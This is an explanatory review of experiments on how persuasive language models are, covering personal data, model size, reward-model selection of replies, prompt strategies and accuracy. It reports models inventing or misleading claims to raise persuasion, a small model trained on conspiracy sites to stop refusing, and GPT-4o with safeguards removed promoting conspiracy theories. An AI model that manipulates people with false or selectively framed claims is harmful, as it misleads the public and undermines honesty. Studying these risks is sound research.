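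Participants read a generic message, read a tailored message or had one of two kinds of six-turn conversation with GPT-4. In the direct conversation, GPT-4 argued its case. In the "motivational interview", it asked questions meant to help people talk themselves into the new position. Control participants read about board games or chatted about them. The researchers expected the order, from least to most persuasive, to be the generic message, the tailored message, the direct conversation and the motivational interview.

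The results didn't follow this order. Most treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the scale, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. GPT-4 had the participants' personal data during both kinds of conversation, so combining tailoring with conversation didn't clearly beat the generic message either. The motivational interview was often the weakest treatment and had no significant effect on views about immigration. The researchers estimate that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between treatments.

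Argyle's team also examined what GPT-4 wrote. The tailored and generic messages differed in presentation, but summaries of their main arguments overlapped heavily. Salvi and colleagues had suspected the opposite in their debates, that personal data might have changed GPT-4's arguments without changing its style. The similar arguments in Argyle's messages may explain why the tailored ones worked about as well as the generic ones.

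Later research got a different result for conversation. In the British experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than with a static message. But they also found very little benefit from personalization, and the experiments were large enough to measure it precisely.

The British researchers tested three ways to personalize messages. The simplest was to add the participant's first rating and their written explanation of it to the model's prompt. The second was to train models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the participant's views and nine other personal details, such as age, party and trust in AI. In the third, a separate model used the same kinds of data to predict which of 12 or 20 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the system sent that reply.

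Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 points on the 0–100 scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The effect without personalization was 8.5 points, so personal data made the models about 5% more persuasive. No method gained more than 1 point in any experiment. By Lehr's rule of thumb, and assuming a standard deviation of 20, an experiment would need about 35,000 people per group to detect a difference of 0.43 points, compared with the 150 in the GPT-4 debate experiment.

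This estimate covers only data the model receives in advance. During a conversation, people reveal their concerns, and a model can respond to them without a profile. Both groups therefore got some tailoring, which may be one reason the profile added so little.

### Why tailoring might add so little

Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose a campaign has one argument about cost and one about fairness. The cost argument moves younger voters by 6 points and older voters by 4, while the fairness argument does the reverse. If the two groups are equally large, sending everyone the same argument moves opinion by 5 points on average, and sending each group its better argument moves it by 6.

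Now suppose the cost argument moves younger voters by 6 points and older voters by 5, while the fairness argument moves them by 5 and 4 points, respectively. The groups still respond differently, but the cost argument works better for both, so the campaign should send it to everyone and gains nothing from knowing a voter's age.

Political persuasion often seems to work like the second example. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research, including 59 experiments with political ads, in which messages affected different kinds of people in broadly similar ways. But they also cite a 2023 study by Ben Tappin and colleagues that found a significant advantage for microtargeting, though only on some issues. Argyle and colleagues explain that Tappin's team tested messages in advance and used machine learning to select the ones that worked best for particular groups. GPT-4 had no such test results and could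 rely only on what it had learned about each group in training.

Models' knowledge of what different groups think may be poor. Hackenburg and Margetts point to an evaluation of nine language models and 22 American demographic groups, in which no model accurately reproduced the groups' opinions. Telling a model to answer as a member of the group helped little. A common training method, in which models learn from people's ratings of their answers, may make this worse by pushing models towards the most common view in each group. A Democrat with unusual opinions would then receive an argument written for a stereotypical Democrat, which could be less convincing than one written for a general audience.

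The null result could mean either that tailoring is a weak strategy or that GPT-4 was bad at it. In the University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*, Hackenburg called both explanations plausible. Only the second gives a reason to expect a different result from better models.

Demographic data also reveal little about why a particular person holds an opinion. Two women of the same age, party and education might oppose a new tax because one can't afford it and the other expects the government to waste the money. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the British experiments the model received participants' own written reasons and the gain was still less than a point.

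### Psychological profiles and richer data

Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the early positive results, responded to the GPT-4 experiment with a letter arguing that the question is when AI can enhance personalized persuasion, not whether it can. According to *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), the letter's two main objections were that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough and that simple demographic facts are a poor substitute for psychological traits.

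Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with the first objection. In their experiment, readers of tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to think that the text would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to them. But they found the second objection puzzling, because party, race, age and gender strongly influence political opinions. Campaigns can also get such data much more easily than psychological profiles. Unlike several studies that Teeny and Matz cited, Hackenburg and Margetts's randomized experiment had a large sample and measured attitude change directly.

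Teeny and Matz are right that one failure with GPT-4 and ten demographic facts doesn't rule out every form of personalization. But asking only when personalization works makes the idea hard to disprove, because its defenders can always blame a null result on the wrong data or a bad prompt. The positive evidence for psychological profiles is also thin. Matz and her co-authors first planned to give ChatGPT each person's full profile, but it tended to write one sentence for each trait instead of a coherent ad, so they used a single trait. Newer models could probably handle full profiles better, but the ads wouldn't necessarily persuade more people.

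*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-4.5, and measured donations of real money. In two preregistered experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant saw six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Each post was generic, tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to a very different sort of person.

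In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, while wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a statistically significant difference worth about a quarter of a cent per post.

This is weak evidence that AI has become better at tailoring. The researchers reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment, so the AI's tailoring was the same in both. But they replaced the human writers, students trained in behavioral science, with ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves. The donation results don't clearly show whether the gain came from the human posts, the AI posts or both. However, participants in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale.

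A chatbot that stores months of conversations could be more persuasive than one given only a list of traits. It could draw on a user's worries, habits and earlier changes of mind, which no short questionnaire would capture. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that repeated contact or hard-to-obtain information might produce effects that their experiments missed. Researchers have also begun to use more intimate data. *Sensed but Not Told* studies models that adapt their persuasion to a person's physiological signals without telling the person. The experiments with demographic data provide little evidence about how well such methods would work.

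### What remains of the GPT-4 debate result

The larger political experiments didn't compare models with people, so they don't overturn the finding that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than human debaters. Caffier and colleagues did compare AI with human writers, and GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more money in both experiments. They found no sign that this advantage depended on personalization.

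The larger experiments undermine the popular explanation that GPT-4 won its debates because it had personal information about its opponents, but they can't rule it out completely because the formats were so different. Hackenburg and Margetts tested only static messages. The British conversations were closer to a debate, but people could talk freely with the model for up to ten turns. In the GPT-4 debates, participants had to argue an assigned side, and GPT-4 wrote only a sentence or two at each stage. Personal facts supplied in advance may be more useful when there is so little time to learn about the other person.

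The two results are also statistically compatible. With a standard deviation of 20 to 30 points, the British gain of 0.43 points is equivalent to raising the odds of higher agreement by roughly 3% to 4%. The debate experiment's wide interval for the benefit of personalization includes a gain that small. But the experiment's best estimate is equivalent to a shift of about 4 to 7 points, at least ten times the British figure.

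## Single messages from 24 models of different size

Even if personal data adds little, language models might become more persuasive by getting bigger. They have improved at many other tasks that way, and in 2024 there was some evidence that they would improve at persuasion too.

### Anthropic's comparison of Claude models

The best-known evidence was Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness*, an April 2024 study of its own Claude models. Anthropic chose 28 topics on which few people have firm opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims about each, 56 in total. For each claim, three people and five Claude models from three generations wrote arguments of about 250 words. The people knew that the most persuasive writer would earn a bonus. The models worked from four prompts, one of which allowed them to make up facts and sources.

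Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and then rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and 3,832 people took part overall. Anthropic measured persuasiveness as the average change in rating.

Each new generation scored higher than the last, among both the small, fast models and the large ones. Human writers scored highest, but the gap between them and the best model, Claude 3 Opus, was not statistically significant. News coverage such as Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024) presented this as equality, but a gap that isn't statistically significant could still be real.

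Chen and colleagues gave Anthropic credit for measuring real changes in attitude, but they found its experimental design unclear. They also noted that people who took part more than once were much more common among readers of the human arguments than among readers of the AI arguments, so the two groups may have differed in more than what they read.

Anthropic also compared averages across all claims rather than comparing arguments for the same claim. Suppose that every argument about space ethics moves people by 1 point and no argument about content moderation moves them at all. If 60% of the ratings for human arguments concern space ethics, but only 40% of the ratings for a model's arguments do, the humans will look 0.2 points more persuasive even if both wrote equally well. Comparing arguments within each claim avoids this. If Anthropic spread its ratings evenly over the claims, the problem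 would be small.

The control group was also weak. Its members read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their answers. Beliefs about such facts don't drift the way opinions about space policy do, so Anthropic may have overstated how much every argument changed people's opinions. This shouldn't affect the ranking of the models.

Anthropic compared generations of models, which is the most serious problem for a claim about size. A new generation usually differs from the last in training data and post-training (further training after the initial training) as well as in size, and Anthropic did not say how large any of its models were. The trend among the small models is also based on only two models.

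### An experiment designed to isolate size

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of model size. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns during training. They ran their preregistered experiment in April and May 2024, before the British conversation experiments that some of them later worked on.

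The researchers took 22 models that anyone can download, from five families and ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Models in the same family mostly had similar designs and training data. The researchers then gave all 22 the same post-training, on 10,000 examples of how to follow instructions. In a pilot with 2,325 people, one Llama model was about equally persuasive whether it had received any of three versions of this training or the much more extensive post-training by its developer, Meta.

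The study also included GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the leading commercial models of the time. Both models' sizes were secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each in the main analysis, although unconfirmed reports put the number closer to 1.7 trillion.

Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college or tightening border restrictions. This produced 720 messages. Of the 25,982 American participants, about three-quarters read one of these messages, 5% read a message written by a human and 20% read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the position on a scale from 0 to 100.

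A message from a model of average size moved attitudes by 5.77 points (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages. The comparison was fairly demanding, because researchers had written those ten messages for an earlier study and found that they worked.

### What logarithmic returns mean

Larger models were more persuasive, and the researchers described the relationship with a logarithmic curve:

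gain in points = 1.26 × ln(new size / old size)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so the gain depends only on how many times larger the new model is. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, a model with ten times as many parameters gains 2.9 points. Doubling the size gains about 0.9 points.

| Increase in parameters | Parameters added | Gain | Gain per billion parameters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million to 700 million | 0.63 billion | 2.9 points | 4.6 points |
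| 700 million to 7 billion | 6.3 billion | 2.9 points | 0.46 points |
| 7 billion to 70 billion | 63 billion | 2.9 points | 0.046 points |

Each further improvement of the same size requires a model with ten times as many parameters. If the amount of training text stays the same, it also requires about ten times as much computation, because training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. Developers often train larger models on more text, in which case the same improvement requires even more computation.

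A logarithmic curve never levels off. Each tenfold increase in model size would add another 2.9 points, half the average effect in the experiment. The 2024 preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* predicted an "imminent ceiling" for short messages, which doesn't fit well with the logarithmic law in its title.

The published version drops the word "law" and compares several possible curves, an analysis that was not preregistered. The best fit was a log-logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises and then flattens. Hackenburg and colleagues extended it beyond their data and estimated that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion. At 30 trillion parameters, the gain would be 1.25 points.

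Other curves fit almost as well as the S-shaped curve but lead to very different forecasts. When the researchers left out one model at a time and used the rest to predict its result, the S-shaped curve had an average error of 1.40, compared with 1.47 for the logarithmic curve and 1.51 for a power law, another common curve for diminishing returns. By their calculation, future models could gain as much as 5 points under the power law. Simply extending the logarithmic curve to 30 trillion parameters gives 5.8.

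Some evidence does suggest that persuasiveness levels off as models grow. If GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had 1.7 trillion parameters, they gained even less from their size than the main analysis assumed, and the S-shaped curve fits better than the others by a wider margin. But the top of the curve depends heavily on these two models, whose sizes are unknown and whose developers post-trained them in their own ways.

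The paper also supports its case by comparing individual models. Neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has only about 7 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment could easily have missed the 4.7-point gap that the logarithmic curve predicts. Under the experiment's assignment rules, about 340 people read messages from each of the smallest models and about 2,400 read messages from each commercial one. If final attitudes had a standard deviation of 30 points, a comparison between groups of those sizes could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more.

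The benefit of using a larger model also varied by issue. Messages about affirmative action had little effect, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. For veterans' healthcare, the average effect and the gain from size were both much larger. Because the study covered only ten issues, a different selection could have produced a noticeably different curve.

### Coherence as an explanation

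The reason larger models did better is a better argument for a ceiling. The researchers gave each message one point each for being readable, staying on the assigned issue and arguing the correct side. Two of them scored 200 messages by hand. GPT-4 then scored the full set, and its scores matched the human ones 96% of the time.

This "task completion" score predicted how persuasive a model was, while message length, reading level, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language did not. Models that averaged 2 points or less out of 3 had an estimated persuasive effect of zero. The smallest model, Pythia-70M, often wrote incoherent, off-topic text. Once the researchers adjusted for task completion, model size no longer had a statistically significant effect.

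If larger models persuade better only because they more reliably write a coherent argument for the right position, making a model larger won't make it more persuasive once it always does this. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores on this measure. A 200-word message also leaves little room for a more capable model to use its other knowledge.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. Task completion rises with model size, but other qualities that the researchers didn't measure, such as the choice of evidence, might too. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this and advise treating the conclusion as tentative. The score is also very crude, since a dull argument and a brilliant one both get 3 points. Coherence doesn't explain Anthropic's results very well either. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, which could presumably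 already write a readable argument on a given topic.

A ceiling on persuasiveness would be only partly reassuring. If a model small enough to run on a laptop writes political messages nearly as persuasive as those of the best commercial models, a propagandist doesn't need the best models.

### GPT-3 and lay writers

Models were as persuasive as ordinary human writers well before Claude 3 Opus. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reported three preregistered experiments with 4,829 Americans. The paper came out in July 2025, but the experiments were run in November and December 2022 with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

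In the first two experiments, participants read an AI message, a message written by a member of the public, or a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing. The human writers for the first experiment competed for a $100 bonus. The third experiment had no human messages and covered four policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave. The table shows effects on policy support, measured on a 0–100 scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

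| Policy | AI vs neutral text | Human vs neutral text | AI vs human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | +0.26 (−1.60 to 2.12) |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) | −0.52 (−1.74 to 0.70) |
| Four other policies | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) | not tested | not tested |

The AI and human messages had similar effects, although the intervals allow for differences of up to about 2 points, which is large given that the messages moved people by only 2 to 4 points. Readers found the AI messages more logical and better informed, and found that the human messages were more original and used more stories. But 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it.

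Bai and colleagues also had people choose the most promising of five AI messages. The chosen messages did 0.94 points better than the AI messages on average, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.052).

These results suggest that "as persuasive as humans" is a low standard. GPT-3, which is older than every Claude model Anthropic tested, already matched members of the public who were trying to win money. Professional campaigners might have done better, but neither Bai's team nor Anthropic tested them.

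Pooled studies don't show a clear trend between generations either. Hölbling and colleagues compared how persuasive GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models were relative to humans and found no significant differences between the models. The GPT-3 group did 0.06 SD worse than the GPT-4 group, but the interval ran from 0.25 SD worse to 0.12 SD better. With so few studies, there could still be a difference as large as many persuasive effects.

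### Later models and other formats

Hackenburg and colleagues expect their results to hold for single political messages, such as emails, leaflets and social media posts, written by models that have no special training in persuasion and know nothing about the reader. Within those limits, a later comparison also shows no sign of a large gain from model size. The British experiments of 2025 included static messages from GPT-4o and from GPT-4.5, which probably took more than five times as much computation to train. The figures Hackenburg and colleagues reported imply effects of about 7.2 points for GPT-4o's messages and 6.9 for GPT-4.5's. The comparison is loose because the two groups came from separate experiments and the models had different post-training.

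The curve is much less useful as a forecast of AI persuasion in general, because it relates persuasiveness to parameters, and developers also improve models in ways that don't make them larger. They could, for example, train a model specifically to persuade. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 8 billion parameters, first on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive text, and then on the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study. The second stage increased attitude change by 0.30 SD compared with the conspiracy training alone.

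That experiment had 835 participants in five groups, barely enough to detect an effect of this size. It also found that GPT-4's messages were no more persuasive than a neutral text, which conflicts with much larger experiments. The experiment is a reason to study training separately from size, but it is weak evidence of how much training can add to persuasiveness.

The format also matters, because a model in a conversation can answer objections and keep supplying new arguments. Abilities that are useless in a 200-word message might help there. In the British experiments, persuasiveness rose by 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in training computation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, conversations with models released in 2025 were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, which earlier models had only matched.

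## Conversations with 19 models: size, training, prompts and accuracy

In their British conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared four ways to make a chatbot more persuasive: using a larger model, training it to persuade, giving it better instructions and supplying it with data about the listener. Personal data added 0.43 points on the 0–100 scale, while the best training method and the best instructions each added more than 2.

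The researchers ran three experiments with 19 models between December 2024 and May 2025, and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. Many people took part more than once, so the 76,977 responses came from 42,357 people. The conversation topics came from either a set of ten issues in opinion polls or a list of 697 political positions.

### Conversation and static messages

Conversations with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than a static message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points. The researchers report these gains as 41% and 52%. The 41% is a little uncertain because they also report a 6.1-point effect for GPT-4o's static message, which would make the gain 48%. The 6.1 figure seems to come only from people who also answered a later survey.

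This comparison doesn't show why conversation works better. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, while a 200-word message takes about one minute to read. People may have responded to the exchange itself or to seeing more arguments. A much longer static text would have helped separate the two explanations.

Argyle's team found no such advantage in their American experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that those experiments were smaller. Even so, the experiments could have detected a gap of 3 points, so something else must explain at least part of the difference in results, perhaps the prompts or the issues.

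### Larger models and better-trained models

The single-message experiment measured size in parameters. For the conversations, the researchers used the amount of computation in a model's initial training, which also depends on how much text the model learned from. For the open models, whose details are public, their figures follow a standard formula:

computation = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

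By this measure, Llama3-8B is larger than Qwen1.5-14B, even though it has fewer parameters, because it was trained on almost four times as many tokens (words or parts of words).

Across 17 models, each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). To hold post-training constant, as in the single-message experiment, the researchers gave a set of open models the same training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, a tenfold increase added 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). The smallest, with half a billion parameters, moved people by 1.2 points. The largest, which had 405 billion parameters and took about 5,000 times as much computation to train, moved them by 8.7.

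Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, a tenfold increase in size added only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Size may still matter for the best models. There were few of them, their sizes were mostly estimates, and differences in post-training could easily hide a gain from size.

The two versions of GPT-4o in the third experiment show how large those differences can be. OpenAI released one in August 2024 and the other in March 2025, and the researchers assumed that both were the same size. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. A model a hundred times larger should gain only 3.19 points, according to the overall trend:

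1.59 × log₁₀(100) ≈ 3.2

The 3.5-point gap includes conversations in which the researchers had added their own persuasion training. Without those, the gap is 3.15 points, about the same as the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in size. Either way, OpenAI's changes over seven months apparently raised persuasiveness as much as such an expensive increase in size would have. Nothing suggests that OpenAI made those changes to make the model more persuasive.

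Two larger models were also less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o, which moved people by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 points, and xAI's Grok-3, which probably took about 12 times as much computation to train as GPT-4o, moved them by 9.1.

### Training a model to persuade

The researchers tried two ways of training models for persuasion. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The gain of 0.26 points was not statistically significant.

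The second method used a reward model, a separate model that judges replies. It worked like this:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations between GPT-4o and participants, along with each participant's ratings before and after.
2. They trained another copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how far the participant's opinion would move.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 possible replies every time the participant wrote something. In the third experiment it drafted 20.
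4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

The gain came from choosing among the persuading model's replies, not from changing the model, so it depended on how much the replies differed and how accurately the reward model ranked them by persuasiveness. If the persuasiveness of replies follows a bell curve and the ranking is perfect, the best of 12 will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.9. The gain is much smaller if the ranking is poor, and there is none if all the replies are the same.

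The reward model added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3 on two open Llama models, but an average of only 0.63 points on the companies' own models. The researchers suggest that the companies' models wrote more consistent replies, which left the reward model less variation to choose from. They also think their method understates what a reward model can do, because it compared only replies written under the same instructions.

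The result for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and can run on a good laptop, attracted the most attention. The reward model raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, an increase of 51%. That put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at about 8.6, and ahead of the 405-billion-parameter Llama without a reward model, at 7.6.

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said this showed that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match massive proprietary ones. That makes it sound easier than it was, because fine-tuning the small model did little. Most of the gain came from a judge built on GPT-4o, itself a large proprietary model, and the researchers didn't test a small judge. The judge was also trained on 56,283 conversations, which at nine minutes each take about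 8,400 hours of participants' time, and the researchers have not released the transcripts. Someone with only a laptop couldn't repeat this, though a government or a rich campaign could afford to.

The better reason to worry about small models is that the 8-billion-parameter Llama was already about 70% as persuasive as GPT-4o before any persuasion training.

### Eight sets of instructions

Changing a model's instructions takes very little effort. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts, most based on theories of how people persuade each other. The table shows results from the third experiment, which tested only companies' own models. Claims are statements that could be fact-checked, and effects are in points relative to the basic prompt.

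| Prompt | Instructions | Claims per conversation | Effect vs basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Give many facts and much evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Mega | Use any of the other strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Debate | Use techniques from debates in Parliament | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as you can | 4.3 | 0 |
| Storytelling | Tell personal and vivid stories | 6.9 | −0.8 |
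| Norms | Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's own values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Across all three experiments, the information prompt had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. This gain of 2.26 points, or 27%, is nearly as large as the reward model's gain for the Llama models, and it requires no training data. The information prompt had the largest effect in three of the four rounds of conversations and came second to the debate prompt in the other.

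Deep canvassing did worst, which is surprising because human canvassers have changed attitudes with it in field experiments. A listener might value being heard by a volunteer on the doorstep but not by a chatbot. A model that spends half of a short conversation asking questions also has less time to argue. The researchers warn against concluding that the method fails in general.

### Claim density

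The prompts that produced the most factual claims were generally the most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Across the eight prompts, information density had a correlation of 0.77 with persuasion, and each additional claim went with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation is very uncertain (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts.

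The reward model also increased the number of claims most where it increased persuasion most. The researchers estimate that claim density accounts for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between conditions, and for 75% among companies' own models. To guard against errors in counting claims, they repeated the analysis with participants' ratings of how much they had learned, and got similar results.

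These results don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers assigned prompts randomly, but a prompt changes many things at once. A model told to give evidence may also sound more confident, write more or ask fewer questions. The norms prompt also fits the theory poorly, since it produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but persuaded people less. This may be because claims about what other people think are not very persuasive.

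Grok-3 is another exception. The next table also uses results from the third experiment, including conversations with and without the reward model. The first number in each cell is for the other seven prompts combined, and the second is for the information prompt.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
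| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

The number of claims per conversation predicts the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o well. With the information prompt, the newer version made 17 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim predicts a gap of about 5 points. The actual gap was 5.0. But the same calculation predicts that Grok-3 would beat the older GPT-4o by more than 7 points, and it won by only 1.4. Adding claims evidently doesn't help every model equally. Perhaps people stop taking in new claims after the first 20 or so, or perhaps Grok-3's claims were less relevant or less believable.

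### The loss of accuracy

The models made too many claims to check by hand, so the researchers used GPT-4o. It extracted 466,769 claims from the models' messages, and a version with web search then rated each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate. For comparison, two professional fact-checkers judged a sample of 198 messages. Their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84 for accuracy and 0.87 for the number of claims.

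That is good agreement, but all 198 messages came from the older GPT-4o, so the test gives little evidence of how well the checker handled other models. The ratings also shifted between experiments. With the information prompt, 56% of GPT-4.5's claims were rated accurate in the second experiment and 72% in the third, while the figure for the older GPT-4o rose by 11 percentage points. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

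Overall, 81% of claims counted as accurate, but the share was lower for the most persuasive models and the most persuasive prompt. The information prompt cut the accurate share of the newer GPT-4o's claims from 78% to 62%, although it included a request for high-quality facts. OpenAI's later post-training made GPT-4o more persuasive and lowered its accuracy by about 12.5 percentage points. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning, which barely affected persuasion, raised accuracy by 4.9 points.

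One possible explanation is that false claims persuade better, because a model that invents its statistics can always make them convincing. Another is that the errors are a by-product of asking for so many facts, because a model asked for 25 in nine minutes runs out of good ones and starts to make mistakes.

Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. When they told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, its estimated persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is a weak test, though, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the conditions in the study gives better evidence. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive.

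The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, training, prompt and personal data. They used machine learning to predict which conditions would work best, then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and moved people who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. They contained 22.5 claims on average, and the checker rated 30% of those claims inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

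A persuader could get almost all of this effect with very little effort. GPT-4.5 with the information prompt reached 15.5 points, averaged over conversations with and without the reward model.

### Why the results both reassure and worry

Owning the largest computers or the best database gives only a modest advantage in persuasion. Before these experiments, it was reasonable to fear that persuasion would improve rapidly as models grew, or that a chatbot with a file on each voter would be hard to resist, but both fears now look exaggerated.

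On the other hand, a shift of 10 points from one nine-minute conversation is already large for political persuasion. The methods that increase it most are also the easiest to copy, since anyone can tell a chatbot to use plenty of facts. The companies can also use post-training to make a model several points more persuasive without anyone outside knowing what changed. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as a way for powerful actors to gain influence over public opinion.

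### Promoting conspiracy theories

Both sides of most political disputes can find true facts to support them, so a position that is almost certainly false is a harder test of whether AI favors the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the theory that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks. The researchers' automatic check classified 91% of the theories as false. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, so that belief could rise or fall. A model then argued either for the theory or against it.

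There was no control group, so the figures in the table are changes from before to after the conversation. Instead of a control group, the researchers relied on earlier experiments in which people who chatted with AI about another topic hardly changed their beliefs. A claim counted as false if it scored below 40 out of 100, a stricter threshold than in the British experiments.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against | False claims, for / against |
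|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, and the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Participants rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it was promoting the theory. But debunking produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion.

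In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of promotion fell by almost two-thirds, while debunking worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't, and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was 64% as effective as the standard model. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for a little over half of the fall in promotion's effect, and the model's failure to promote the theory accounts for the rest.

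This experiment was not preregistered separately. Its new prompt told the model to be truthful and also removed the earlier prompts' explicit permission to invent evidence, so the resulting difference is probably larger than a truthfulness instruction would make to an ordinary chatbot.

It still suggests that false claims sometimes help. The conversations in all three experiments contained 12 or 13 substantive claims on average, so a lack of facts doesn't explain why the model became less persuasive. The British experiments found no benefit from false claims, but both results can be right. An invented figure adds little to an argument for higher defence spending, because the model has plenty of true material, but false claims may help more when it argues that aircraft spray mind-control chemicals, because it will soon run out of true ones.

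Even the truthful model raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. An example is stressing suspicious details while leaving out the innocent explanation. Fact-checking each claim separately would find little wrong.

Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, after the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came within minutes and addressed exactly what each person had heard, which seldom happens when people encounter a persuasive falsehood online.

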